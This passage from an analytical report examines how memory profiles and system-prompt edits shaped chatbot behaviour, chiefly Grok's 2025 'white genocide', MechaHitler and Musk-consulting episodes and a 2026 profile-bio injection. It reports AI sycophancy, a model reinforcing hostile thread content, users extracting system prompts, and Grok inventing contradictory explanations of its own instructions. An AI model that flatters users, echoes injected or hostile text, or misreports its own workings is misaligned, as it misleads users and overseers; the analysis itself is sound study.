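With the minimal prompt, replacing the chat with extracted notes more than doubled the rate. Presenting the full chat as "available memories" raised it too, by about 9 points, even though no information was missing. This fits the suspicion that the instruction to personalize caused part of the effect in the student experiment.

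The notes seem to do harm because they record what the user said and leave out the assistant's reply. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate was similar whether the assistant had endorsed the user's mistake (43.7%) or firmly corrected it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake. Prose summaries of the whole chat produced less sycophancy than extracted notes at every length tested, so shortening alone doesn't explain the harm.

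The harm doesn't require extraction, though. Hu and colleagues also tested plain retrieval, which fetches relevant text without first building a profile. On questions containing a factual error, it left GPT-4o-mini about as sycophantic as the more elaborate systems did. The researchers also found that, after adjusting for length, models' attention to retrieved memories was more than twice their attention to the user's question. Attention measures how strongly a model's internal calculations draw on each part of the text, but a high value doesn't prove that this part determined the answer.

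### What reduces it

If missing corrections are the problem, a memory system should keep them. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, with GPT-5.2 answering the questions. They also checked whether the model could still recall facts from long conversations.

| Version | Sycophancy on moral questions | Accuracy of recall |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Mem0 | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
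| Extraction from the assistant's messages as well | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary of the chat instead of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Neither of the two more effective changes is ready for a real product. The researchers labeled the assistant's messages as the user's to get Mem0 to read them, and the resulting notes often attributed the mistake and its correction to the same person. The summaries had no way to update old information, so contradictions would build up over months of use.

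Inserting memories more selectively can reduce sycophancy, but it can also keep the chatbot from using helpful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried including only memories whose wording was close enough to the question. The strictest setting reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%, which is little better than having no memory. Having another language model choose the memories barely affected sycophancy. Hu and colleagues also found that the methods that most reduced inappropriate use of memories often made the chatbot worse at remembering things it should.

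Changing the weights may help as well. GPT 5.1 showed no significant increase in the student experiment, and OpenAI had begun penalizing sycophancy in training with GPT-5. But GPT-5.2, a later model, still did badly on moral questions when given Mem0's notes, so resistance to one kind of profile doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

### Memory's part in April 2025

The claim that memory "compounded" the April flattery could mean two things. The weaker version is that stored memories made replies from the new weights more flattering. The stronger version is that they increased flattery more with the new weights than with the old ones. In an invented example, 10% of replies from the March weights are flattering without memories and 15% with them, while for the April weights the figures are 40% and 60%. Memory then adds 5 percentage points before the update and 20 after it, so both versions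 are true.

OpenAI has published none of these four numbers. Its remark about "some cases" supports the weaker version for some users, and the later experiments make that version easy to believe. GPT-4o was among the 14 models in which a matching profile increased inappropriate agreement, and it did poorly in PersistBench. Neither test used the April weights or ChatGPT's memory system. The stronger version is plausible because the update trained the model to use memory better, which could have made it more responsive to a user's stored beliefs.

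The timing suggests that memory was not the main cause. OpenAI expanded the memory feature on 10 April, but the wave of complaints came two weeks later, within hours of the release of the new weights. Five weeks after the rollback, OpenAI began extending the feature to free users. It may have had commercial reasons, but the decision would have been strange if the company believed that memory had caused most of the trouble.

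Paying users in Britain had the new weights without access to past chats, while those in the United States could have both. OpenAI could have compared the two groups' conversations, allowing for other differences between them, to estimate roughly what the expanded memory added. Without such a comparison, the evidence supports the claim that memory made the flattery worse for some users, but not that it did so for most.

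## Edits to Grok's system prompt in February and May 2025

Unlike a memory profile, which affects one user, a system prompt applies to everyone who uses the product, so a single edit can change all their answers. Grok's system prompt had two notorious edits in early 2025. Users found the text of the February edit, and xAI confirmed it. xAI described the May edit in one sentence but did not release its text.

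### How an edit reaches every reply

The system prompt can be a single text file, which the harness reads afresh for every reply. If an employee saves a new version, s′, the next reply to anyone comes from

p_θ(y | s′, m, r, h, x)

with the same weights θ as before. Nobody has to test the new version first, and users have nothing to install. Undoing the edit is just as quick, though conversations already under way still contain replies written under the bad version.

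Companies use prompt edits for routine repairs. Platformer reports that Drew Breunig read Claude's 17,000-word system prompt and found many "hotfixes", lines that address problems discovered after release. One is a statement that Donald Trump is president, which the model could not have learned from training data that ended in October 2024.

Changing what a model has learned is much slower than editing its prompt. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, said in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* that if a model kept telling people to eat one stone a day, fixing it would be time-consuming and technically difficult. Adding a line to the prompt is tempting because it is quicker, but its effects are hard to predict. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization,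 warned that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how chatbots respond.

### The February instruction

xAI released its Grok 3 model in February 2025. Grok soon made headlines by naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. About a week after the release, a user asked who the biggest disinformation spreader on X was and told Grok to print all the instructions it followed in finding an answer. According to eWeek, the reply listed rules that the user had not supplied, including one to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

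The Decoder (2025) reported that the line was among Grok's instructions for searching. It instructed the model to disregard part of the retrieved text, r, which removed much of the evidence for naming either man, but it didn't dictate a conclusion about them. It made no difference to questions for which the search returned no such source.

A user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the instruction. VentureBeat reported that Walls also got Grok to bypass it briefly and write a profane rebuke of both men. The model could evidently still criticize them, as one would expect if only the prompt had changed. But Walls's messages were also in the context, so the rebuke doesn't show how Grok would have answered an ordinary question.

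Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the edit on 23 February. He wrote that an employee had made it because they thought it would help, and that xAI reverted it as soon as users pointed it out. In other posts he described the employee as a former OpenAI worker who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and said that Musk was not involved. Outsiders had seen the instruction, but Babuschkin's account was their only source for who wrote it and why.

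Removing the line may not have fully restored the earlier answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training or adjusting the probabilities of particular outputs. When someone called for more openness about them, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

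The answers may have changed for more innocent reasons. Grok's searches in April would have found different posts and articles, including coverage of the February controversy, and a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The tests do show that answers can change even when the prompt does not.

### "White genocide" under unrelated posts

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with replies about violence against white farmers in South Africa. Users had tagged it to ask about HBO's name changes, cuts to Medicaid, an investment by Qatar and a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, first documented the pattern, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it independently.

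Some replies answered the question before changing the subject. When a baseball podcast asked about the shortstop Gunnar Henderson, Grok gave a statistic for his season and then turned to "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song that some people consider an incitement to kill white farmers. Other replies, including one about a pitcher's salary, ignored the question. Grok also explained the supposed genocide in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a *Star Wars* character.

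When users complained that a reply was off topic, Grok would often apologize and then return to South Africa. An instruction in the system prompt would explain this. A complaint adds a message to the conversation but doesn't change the system prompt, so the model receives the same instruction for its next reply. By then the conversation also contains an earlier reply about South Africa, which makes another mention more likely.

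The replies stopped within hours. Late on Thursday, 15 May, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day, xAI posted a statement, which VentureBeat printed in full. The company said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt for Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May. According to xAI, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and the person who made it had circumvented the company's code review.

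xAI gave no time for the reversal. 404 Media describes the off-topic replies as lasting all Wednesday afternoon, so the instruction had probably been in place for several hours before it drew much attention.

### Why the topic spread

An instruction about South Africa is in the model's context even when the question is about baseball. The model has to treat the instruction as irrelevant every time to keep it out of the answer. Even a small error rate would be conspicuous, because nearly all questions are unrelated to South Africa.

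Suppose, with invented numbers, that one question in 1,000 is about South Africa and that the instruction makes Grok bring up the country in 1% of replies on other subjects. Out of 100,000 questions, 100 would be about South Africa, and about 999 of the other replies would mention it off-topic, roughly ten for every question about the country. Reports from 14 May suggest a rate far higher than 1%, though nobody has published a count.

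A high rate suggests that the instruction's wording caused the problem. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton, got Grok to print a purported verbatim copy of the instruction. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot blames ‘programming error’ for Holocaust denial* (2025) quotes it at length. It begins "When responding to queries" and tells Grok to accept the narrative of white genocide as real. Tufekci argued that an employee had meant to write a narrow answer for questions about racial violence in South Africa, but had worded those first four words so broadly that the instruction applied to every question.

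The rest of the text fits this theory badly, because it also instructs Grok to reflect this perspective "even if the query is unrelated". If the text is genuine, its author explicitly asked for off-topic replies, at least in this second phrase. Otherwise, the four words aren't evidence about the edit.

A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database suggests that even without such an explicit instruction, falsely telling Grok that the violence was real could have distorted its answers to unrelated questions.

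Until xAI's statement, a change to the prompt was only the leading explanation. Guzdial favored it because a more careful change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the prompt, but told 404 Media that faulty fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) could have made the model apply a newly learned pattern too widely. He also mentioned the method Anthropic had used in 2024 to make a version of Claude bring up the Golden Gate Bridge constantly, which was to identify and amplify the parts of the network that represented the bridge. Fast Company (2025) judged that outsiders could not directly tell whether the cause was the prompt, post-training or a hallucination (a false statement made up by the model).

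Grok's quick recovery supports xAI's account, since restoring a text file takes minutes. But it doesn't rule out a change to the model's weights, because a company can also reload old weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### Whether Grok resisted the instruction

Many of the off-topic replies disputed the claim they raised. The reply about Henderson said that official data showed farm murders were part of broader crime, and that mainstream analyses found no conclusive evidence of genocide. The reply about the pitcher's salary cited a 2025 South African ruling that called the narrative "imagined". Another, printed by Fortune (2025), expressed skepticism of both sides.

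The model's training may have limited the prompt's effect. On this reading, the edit had more control over what Grok talked about than over what it concluded. The weights still favored well-supported statements, and searches could have supplied the court ruling.

Tufekci's text, however, includes an instruction to "acknowledge the complexity of the issue", so a reply that gave both sides may have followed the prompt. The skeptical reply in Fortune fits the text quite well. The Henderson reply fits less well, because Grok relied on mainstream analyses to dismiss the claims, and the text also calls for skepticism towards mainstream narratives that dismiss them. If the text is genuine, the Henderson reply is fairly good evidence that the prompt's control was limited.

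Other replies mentioned the instruction itself. Asked "Are we f----d?", Grok linked the question to white genocide, "which I am instructed to accept as real". In a later reply quoted by The Express Tribune, Grok said the instruction conflicted with its design to give evidence-based answers. Mentioning the instruction is the easiest way for a model to connect an unrelated question to South Africa, so these replies aren't necessarily a protest. The text Tufekci obtained doesn't include a request to keep the instruction secret.

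Measuring the model's resistance to the inserted lines would require running the same questions through the same weights with and without those lines, then counting how many answers endorsed the claim. xAI could have done this. Many of the original replies were deleted from X, so outsiders have only the ones people saved, often because they were strange.

### Why Grok's own account is weak evidence

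A model can sometimes repeat its system prompt accurately because the text is in its context. The February instruction was discovered this way. But a model can also invent a plausible instruction, and a reader cannot tell from the reply alone whether the instruction is real.

In May, Grok could read posts on X, where people were already speculating about a changed prompt, and it could have made up an explanation from them. In the conversation that Futurism examined, it cited users' posts and news reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it. A reply based on those sources repeats what people had guessed, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

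Grok's explanations also contradicted each other. It told Fortune that xAI had explicitly directed it to accept the narrative. The Present Age (2025) printed a later reply that denied any directive and blamed an "over-weighted subset of training data". After xAI's statement, Grok attributed the incident to a "rogue employee". The model cannot observe its own training or xAI's staff, so it could only guess about them or repeat what others had written.

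Tufekci's text deserves more weight than those explanations because it concerns something that would have been in the context. It also matches the replies, which mention "Kill the Boer" and complexity, but an invented text could match them just as well, since Grok's earlier replies were public. Identical wording from many separate conversations would have been better evidence, especially if users had collected it before the story spread. Babuschkin's confirmation settled the question for the February edit.

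xAI appears never to have published the inserted text. VentureBeat noted that the company had given no names or technical details of what changed. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, an account of the incident for AI developers, likewise found that xAI had disclosed neither the change nor who made it. In 2026, a PC Gamer article by Edser could still describe the edit only in the words of the original statement. The prompts that xAI began publishing after the incident are the ones it wanted Grok to have, so they don't fill the gap.

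### The Holocaust reply

On Thursday 15 May, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok gave the established figure of about six million, then expressed skepticism about it "without primary evidence, as numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It added that the scale of the tragedy was undeniable and condemned the genocide. The US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes gross minimization of the number of victims.

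The explanation that circulated for Grok's answer on the Holocaust was a "programming error" on 14 May. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* attributes this explanation to xAI, but The Independent quotes it from Grok. The Decoder reported on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the answer was related to the unauthorized edit. In another reply, quoted in a second Futurism article, Grok called the answer "nuanced, not skeptical".

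A connection is still plausible. Grok's doubts about the Holocaust used much the same language as the text that Tufekci obtained, which calls for "more primary data" and skepticism towards mainstream narratives. The Decoder suggests that the model had applied an instruction about South Africa to another subject. In that case, the instruction would have changed how Grok treated evidence about the Holocaust, rather than inserting the topic of South Africa into an unrelated answer as it did in the baseball replies.

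The timing doesn't fit this theory well, because the South African replies had stopped on Wednesday and the Holocaust reply came on Thursday. xAI might have removed the edit in stages, or a more general instruction to distrust the mainstream might have been in the prompt all along. Nobody outside the company can tell without the prompt's history for those two days. By Sunday 18 May, Grok was giving the six million figure and attributing it to extensive historical evidence.

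### What xAI promised

xAI announced three remedies in its statement. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock for incidents that automated systems missed.

xAI did publish prompts for both the Grok assistant and the bot on X. Publication makes it easier to criticize instructions that the company stands behind. It is less useful against an edit like the one in May, because someone who bypasses review to change the live prompt has no reason to update the public copy. Willison found in July that xAI was still updating the copy by hand.

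Mandatory review deals with that problem more directly. Its value depends on what reviewers look for, since someone reading a new sentence in the prompt may not foresee how it will affect answers to thousands of unrelated questions. Riedl had said that if a prompt edit was to blame, xAI had released it without sufficient testing, but the three remedies did not include a promise to test prompts before release.

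Monitoring can shorten an incident, but only after bad replies have appeared. Engadget reported that the July failure still lasted 16 hours.

Platformer called the monitoring team a rare investment by Musk in trust and safety, "assuming xAI actually follows through". Platformer had some reason for doubt, because xAI had just missed its own deadline for publishing a final AI safety framework. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 for complaining that it neglected safety in developing Grok. His allegations aren't specifically about the May edit.

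### Doubts about the "unauthorized" edit

xAI had now blamed an individual's unapproved edit twice in three months, and both edits favored views or interests of its owner. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had accused a major political party there of promoting white genocide. He posted more such claims the day after the incident. The Trump administration had just resettled a group of white South Africans as refugees, which had put the subject in the news. The Decoder saw the episode as part of a pattern of steering Grok in line with Musk's agenda.

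xAI did not say who made the change, which also left room for suspicion. Its promise to stop employees from bypassing review implies that an employee was responsible. CNN attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to the company, but the phrase appears in Grok's replies, not in xAI's statement. When a Rolling Stone writer asked whether Musk was responsible, Grok's reply included the word "juicy" to describe the theory and the argument that the boss wouldn't need to sneak around. The argument has some merit, but Grok had no access to inside information about the change.

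The crudeness of the edit doesn't establish who was behind it or why. An employee acting alone might well have skipped testing, but so might one hurrying to please a superior. Someone deliberately trying to spread the claim would presumably have kept it out of replies about baseball, but people who write prompts often misjudge how a model will apply them. VentureBeat listed a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment as possible explanations and could not choose between them.

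xAI shaped Grok's politics through training as well as through the system prompt. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* cites internal documents, seen by Business Insider, in which the company told the people labeling its training data to mark examples of "woke ideology". Such guidance affects the model's weights, and publishing system prompts doesn't reveal it.

Whether the May edit was unauthorized depends on who wrote it and who knew about it. xAI's records of changes to the prompt could show which account made the edit and whether anyone approved it, but the company has not released them.

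## Old instructions and hostile posts in Grok's context in July 2025

According to xAI, a software update in July 2025 restored discarded instructions to Grok's prompt, including one to match the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said nobody had tampered with the prompt. By this account, both the operator's instructions and the posts other users had written earlier in the thread contributed at runtime to Grok's praise of Hitler. Whether those two sources were enough to produce it is still disputed.

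### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users would notice a difference. *No, Grok, No*, a newsletter post by Zvi that collects many of Grok's replies from that week, quotes an early one in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On Sunday or Monday, xAI also added a line about "politically incorrect" claims to Grok's published system prompt.

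At about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated what it called an upstream code path, meaning software that prepares the model's input. According to the statement in Engadget, the update unexpectedly added a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that still existed but were no longer meant for use.

By Tuesday Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. The NPR story *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (Michigan Public, 2025) reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust and that other users got it to write violent rape narratives. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

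xAI says that it noticed bad replies on Tuesday morning and began investigating at once. It disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM Pacific, a little over 16 hours after the update, according to *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the company's thread. The thread gives "increased abusive usage" as the reason. It doesn't say how many hours passed between the first warning and the shutdown, which would be the fairest test of the round-the-clock monitoring xAI had promised in May.

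The bot answered only with images for a while afterwards. That night the Grok account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The measure sounds like an output filter, though xAI didn't describe it. The full explanation came late on Friday 11 July.

### The lines that xAI blamed

xAI said it had found the causes through "multiple ablations and experiments". Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines it singled out, which come to this:

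- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- Grok should reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging", without repeating information already in the post.

xAI described the effects of these lines mostly as a group. It said they led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" to be engaging, which fits the third line best. They also made Grok reinforce any leanings users had already brought out, including hate speech in the same thread. xAI tied only one effect to a particular line, saying that the instruction about tone made Grok prioritize earlier posts in the thread over answering responsibly or refusing. It gave no separate effect for the line about offending people.

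The instruction not to repeat the post may have done harm that xAI didn't mention. A reply that has to match a hostile post's tone without restating it must add something new in the same tone, which could fairly be called escalation.

xAI published no numbers from its ablations, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed. Nor can an ablation show what a line would do alone. If hostile replies required both the instruction to be engaging and the instruction to match tone, removing either one would stop them, and both would look like the culprit. The company deleted the whole set of old instructions, but the public has seen only these three lines of it.

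### How one reply shaped the next

Suppose a user tags Grok in a thread beneath a hostile post. The harness puts the thread into the context as part of h, the conversation so far, and the instruction about tone makes a hostile answer more likely. If Grok posts one, it becomes part of the thread. The context for the next question then contains two hostile posts, one of them Grok's own, and both influence the next answer.

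Made-up figures give an idea of how much this feedback matters. Say that Grok gives a hostile reply 10% of the time when the thread contains one hostile post, and 40% of the time once it has already given a hostile reply there. The chance that its nth reply is hostile is then

0.4 − 0.3 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that a reply is hostile starts at 10% and reaches 28% by the tenth reply. Over ten replies, Grok would write about two hostile ones on average, compared with one if its earlier replies had no effect. People who want hateful replies strengthen this feedback loop by gathering where Grok has already produced some.

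In the best-known thread, a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok named an account called Cindy Steinberg, which had apparently celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and commented on the surname, "Every damn time, as they say." When users asked what that meant, Grok answered with stereotypes about Jews. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, then drew attention to the replies. Someone replying to Torba asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. NPR found that the screenshot came from a video years older than the floods and that the account seemed to have nothing to do with the woman in it.

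Mirroring explains the later steps better than the first. The Steinberg account's post cruelly attacked white children, and copying its tone would not by itself produce an antisemitic catchphrase. The phrase must have come from other posts in the context or from the model's training. Screenshots can't show which, because, as Zvi points out, messages to Grok can contain instructions that readers don't see.

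Goedecke, in *Mecha-Hitler, Grok*, an essay on chatbot personalities, thought the name "MechaHitler" so specific that it probably appeared in the system prompt, but none of the three lines contains it. Zvi's discussion of one exchange implies that a user had pressed Grok to choose between that name and "Gigajew". If so, the word was in Grok's context even if xAI had not put it there.

### The published line

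Many people first blamed an instruction, published by xAI, that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that the claims were well substantiated. Some coverage confused this instruction with the deprecated line about people who are politically correct, a separate one with similar wording and a different history.

| Instruction | Dates | In xAI's published prompts | Blamed by xAI |
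|---|---|---|---|
| Caution about X posts and search results | Removed about 6 July | Yes | No |
| "Politically incorrect" claims allowed if well substantiated | Added 6 or 7 July, removed 8 July | Yes | No |
| Three deprecated lines | About 11 PM on 7 July to 3:13 PM on 8 July | First line never | Yes |

NPR dates the published change to Sunday, and Fortune dates it to Monday. Either way, the published line was added before the deprecated ones came back. It was also removed after they were, late on Tuesday according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*. These dates apply to the public copy, which xAI updated by hand, as Willison complained in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*.

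Both kinds of instruction were probably in Grok's context for most or all of the 16 hours. xAI's account covers only the deprecated instructions. It leaves out why the company removed the published line on the same day and whether the ablations tested that line.

The timing gives some support to xAI's version. For about a day before 11 PM on Monday, the published line was in force without the others, and Grok's answers in that period seem to have been partisan rather than Nazi. But Zvi describes a thread, which he places before the worst replies, in which Grok agreed that a particular group put subversive themes into Hollywood films and named Jewish executives. If that thread predates the update, the deprecated lines can't explain it. Users were also paying more attention to Grok by Tuesday and trying harder to provoke it, so the update isn't the only possible explanation for the difference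 between Monday and Tuesday.

The removal of cautionary instructions may also have contributed. Wyatt Walls, who had helped expose the February instruction, noticed that a "much larger change" about two days earlier had removed lines about being careful with posts on X and search results. Strangers can easily steer a model that treats their posts as reliable sources and copies their tone. After the incident, xAI restored some caution. The earlier prompt had Grok assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. In the new prompt, printed in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI added X users to that warning and instructed Grok to avoid engaging directly with people who seemed to be manipulating or provoking it.

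The new prompt still permitted politically incorrect claims if they rested on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". xAI evidently either didn't think the permission itself was the problem or wanted to keep it anyway.

### Whether the language model was to blame

xAI's apology, printed by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), called the cause "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". On 12 July, within a day of that statement, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative (2025) reproduces the post, in which Musk also said it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" Grok and MechaHitler. A foundation model is the general model that later training and prompts adapt, so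 this places at least part of the fault in the weights.

The two statements can both be true. The effect of added instructions, like that of a memory profile, depends on the weights even when the weights stay the same. The update can be the whole reason Grok behaved differently on Tuesday, but it would have done almost nothing to a model whose weights made praise of Hitler extremely improbable in any context. "Independent" is accurate if it means xAI didn't change the model that night, but misleading if it means another model would have done the same.

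Both xAI and Musk also had a product to promote. xAI was launching a new model, Grok 4, that week, and an explanation that didn't blame the language model was convenient. Musk's post also promised that the next foundation model would be much better.

Several observers doubted that a prompt could have this much effect. Zvi was "very confident" that adding the published line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused similar behavior, and thought fine-tuning was the most likely cause. Zvi was writing on 9 July, before xAI had revealed the other lines, so the prediction doesn't apply to them. Goedecke also suspected training, because the replies seemed too extreme for a system prompt alone to produce. Goedecke cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also began to praise Nazis and give deceptive advice. Training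 Grok to be somewhat more right-wing might similarly have produced traits that nobody intended.

This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that xAI retrained the bot's model that week is thin. Musk's announcement on 4 July came before the published prompt change, and a user remarked on the partisan answers when the public prompts reportedly hadn't changed. New weights would explain those answers, but so would a new way of choosing sources or a live prompt that differed from the public copy.

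Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* relays Walls's more specific theory that the bot was already running Grok 4 before its official release. According to PolitiFact, Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July. Walls pointed out that the bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as though it were Musk, and that Grok 4 turned out to have an odd habit of consulting Musk's opinions. The resemblance is suggestive, but as Goedecke suggested, a prompt asking Grok to respond the way Musk would could also have produced the Epstein reply.

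Zvi noted that, by all reports, Grok's private chatbot was unaffected, and xAI said the same of every other service that used a Grok model. If the private chatbot and the bot had the same weights, this is good evidence that the context caused the outburst. If the bot was secretly running a newer model, the two differed in both weights and prompt, so comparing them can't show which was responsible.

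Four comparisons would do better, using threads saved from 8 July:

| What to run | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| The bot's weights, with and without the deprecated lines | The effect of the lines |
| Earlier Grok weights with the same lines | Any contribution from new training |
| Other companies' models with the same lines | Whether Grok was unusually easy to push |
| The bot's weights and the same lines, on ordinary threads | Whether the lines needed hostile posts to do harm |

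xAI's ablations were of the first kind. They can support the claim that the lines mattered, but not that the model didn't, since every run presumably used the same model. Nobody appears to have published the third comparison, although anyone could paste the three lines into another model's prompt. A faithful copy would also need the rest of the deprecated set. *Don't Change My View* used Grok 4's real prompt, with the "politically incorrect" sentence still in it, but to test a method of detecting prompt changes.

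The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the closest public experiment. New York Times reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

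Published prompts can therefore shift Grok's politics a good deal, but not always in the same direction. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). These were survey questions asked without a thread, so the answers are weak evidence of how Grok would respond to a crowd of people goading it.

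On balance, the deprecated lines are the best explanation for the sudden change on 8 July. They were added and removed at about the same times as the behavior started and stopped, and they fit the way the threads escalated. The model's weights probably also affected how bad the replies became. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised by toxic output from a model trained on unfiltered online data, and that the prompt changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce it.

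### Grok 4 searches for itself and for Musk

Goedecke had noticed that the incident could also continue through search. Even if xAI removed every mention of Grok from its training data, a model that searched the web or X would still "get told that it's a Nazi" and might act accordingly.

Something similar happened within days, when people asked Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it ran a search, and the results included a viral meme about MechaHitler. xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that this led to "undesirable results". On 8 July, Grok's replies had fed back into the same thread within minutes. This time they spread through jokes and news coverage and reached a different model as retrieved text, r, which deleting the original posts could not prevent.

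In the other failure, Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts when users asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* describes a run in which the search returned 10 web pages and 19 tweets, and Grok then answered "Israel". Grok wrote in its visible reasoning that Musk's stance could provide context, "given his influence". Another user saw Grok look up its own previously reported positions instead and answer "Palestine".

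Nobody found an instruction telling Grok to consult Musk, which would have been the simplest explanation. Read quotes a more innocent guess, that Grok often looks up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it has information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. xAI similarly said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then searched for what the company or Musk might have said in order to align itself with them. The search results swayed the answer, but the decision to search seems to have come largely from training.

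xAI responded with new lines in the prompts. One said that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another dealt with questions about Grok's own identity, behavior or preferences. For these, it said, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and Grok should rely on its own knowledge and values and avoid searching. xAI later added "even when asked" to this instruction.

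If Grok obeys the line in the second fix, it can't look up its own recent behavior, which its training data doesn't cover. Someone who asks about the MechaHitler incident may therefore get a worse answer from Grok than from a rival chatbot.

xAI didn't regard the prompt as a complete repair. A developer's comment in an updated prompt, reported in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), said that basing preferences on its developers' public remarks was not the desired policy for "a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". For this fault, unlike the one on 8 July, the company put part of the cause in the model itself.

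### Text from profile bios in August 2026

In August 2026 users made Grok post extreme statements without any known change by xAI. They put a false accusation that Musk viewed child sexual abuse material, or a call for his assassination, in their X profile bios and asked Grok to repeat the bios word for word. Grok did so in public replies under its own name. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that the posts soon disappeared and that some of the accounts were banned.

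The article and Grok both call this prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model is processing. The label fits only loosely, because the bios mostly contained statements and the user openly asked Grok to repeat them. Grok's mistake was to copy a stranger's words into a public post without checking whether it should. Here an ordinary request led Grok to echo other people, whereas in July 2025 it did so because of xAI's own instruction.

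The hate-speech check that xAI announced after the MechaHitler replies either didn't cover such text or missed it. xAI issued no formal statement about the episode, so the only explanation came from Grok, whose statements about its own software are unreliable. A filter on Grok's posts could catch the worst phrases. Stopping the trick more generally is harder, because requests to quote a profile are usually harmless and can be useful, for example when the bio gives a job title.

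## Why instructions in the context can outweigh training

Post-training makes a chatbot both refuse to praise Hitler and follow its system prompt. The main explanation for incidents like Grok's is that a harmful line in the system prompt works because the chatbot was trained to follow that prompt. Another explanation is that training gives a model a default character and the context can bring out a different one. Researchers tested both ideas in 2026, mostly on open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter.

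### Training in obedience

A model that has only been pre-trained continues instructions as it would any other text, perhaps by adding more instructions, rather than following them. Post-training rewards it for following instructions in the prompt, and commercial products depend on this. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service bot on another company's model and tells it in the system prompt to discuss only the bank's accounts. That instruction is of little use if any customer can cancel it by typing "ignore that". Developers therefore train models to rank the sources of their instructions, which is called the instruction hierarchy.

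OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which every instruction has an authority level. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. OpenAI's rules come first. Developers, OpenAI's term for operators who build on its models, direct their applications within those rules, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

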